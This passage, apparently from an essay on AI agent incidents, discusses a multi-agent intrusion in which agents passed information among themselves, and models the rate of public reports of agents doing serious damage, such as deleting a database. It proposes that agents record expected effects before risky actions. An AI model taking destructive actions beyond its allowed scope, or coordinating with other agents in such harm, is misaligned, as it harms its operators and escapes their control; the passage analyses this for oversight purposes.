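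The scale of the intrusion makes it hard to treat the agents as one careless actor. They passed information to one another, so some may have acted on plans whose consequences others had considered or ignored. The agents may therefore have differed in how much they foresaw.

None of these incidents shows how common such failures are. Suppose that agents carry out N tasks in which they could do serious damage, that they do it with probability q, and that people report a share r of the cases. The expected number of public reports is

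N × q × r

Incident reports could double because agents became more dangerous, because companies gave them twice as many tasks, or because companies became twice as willing to disclose accidents. An agent that predicts it is about to delete a database and stops to ask produces no incident report. Companies could count those cases too if their agents recorded, before each risky action, what they expected it to change.
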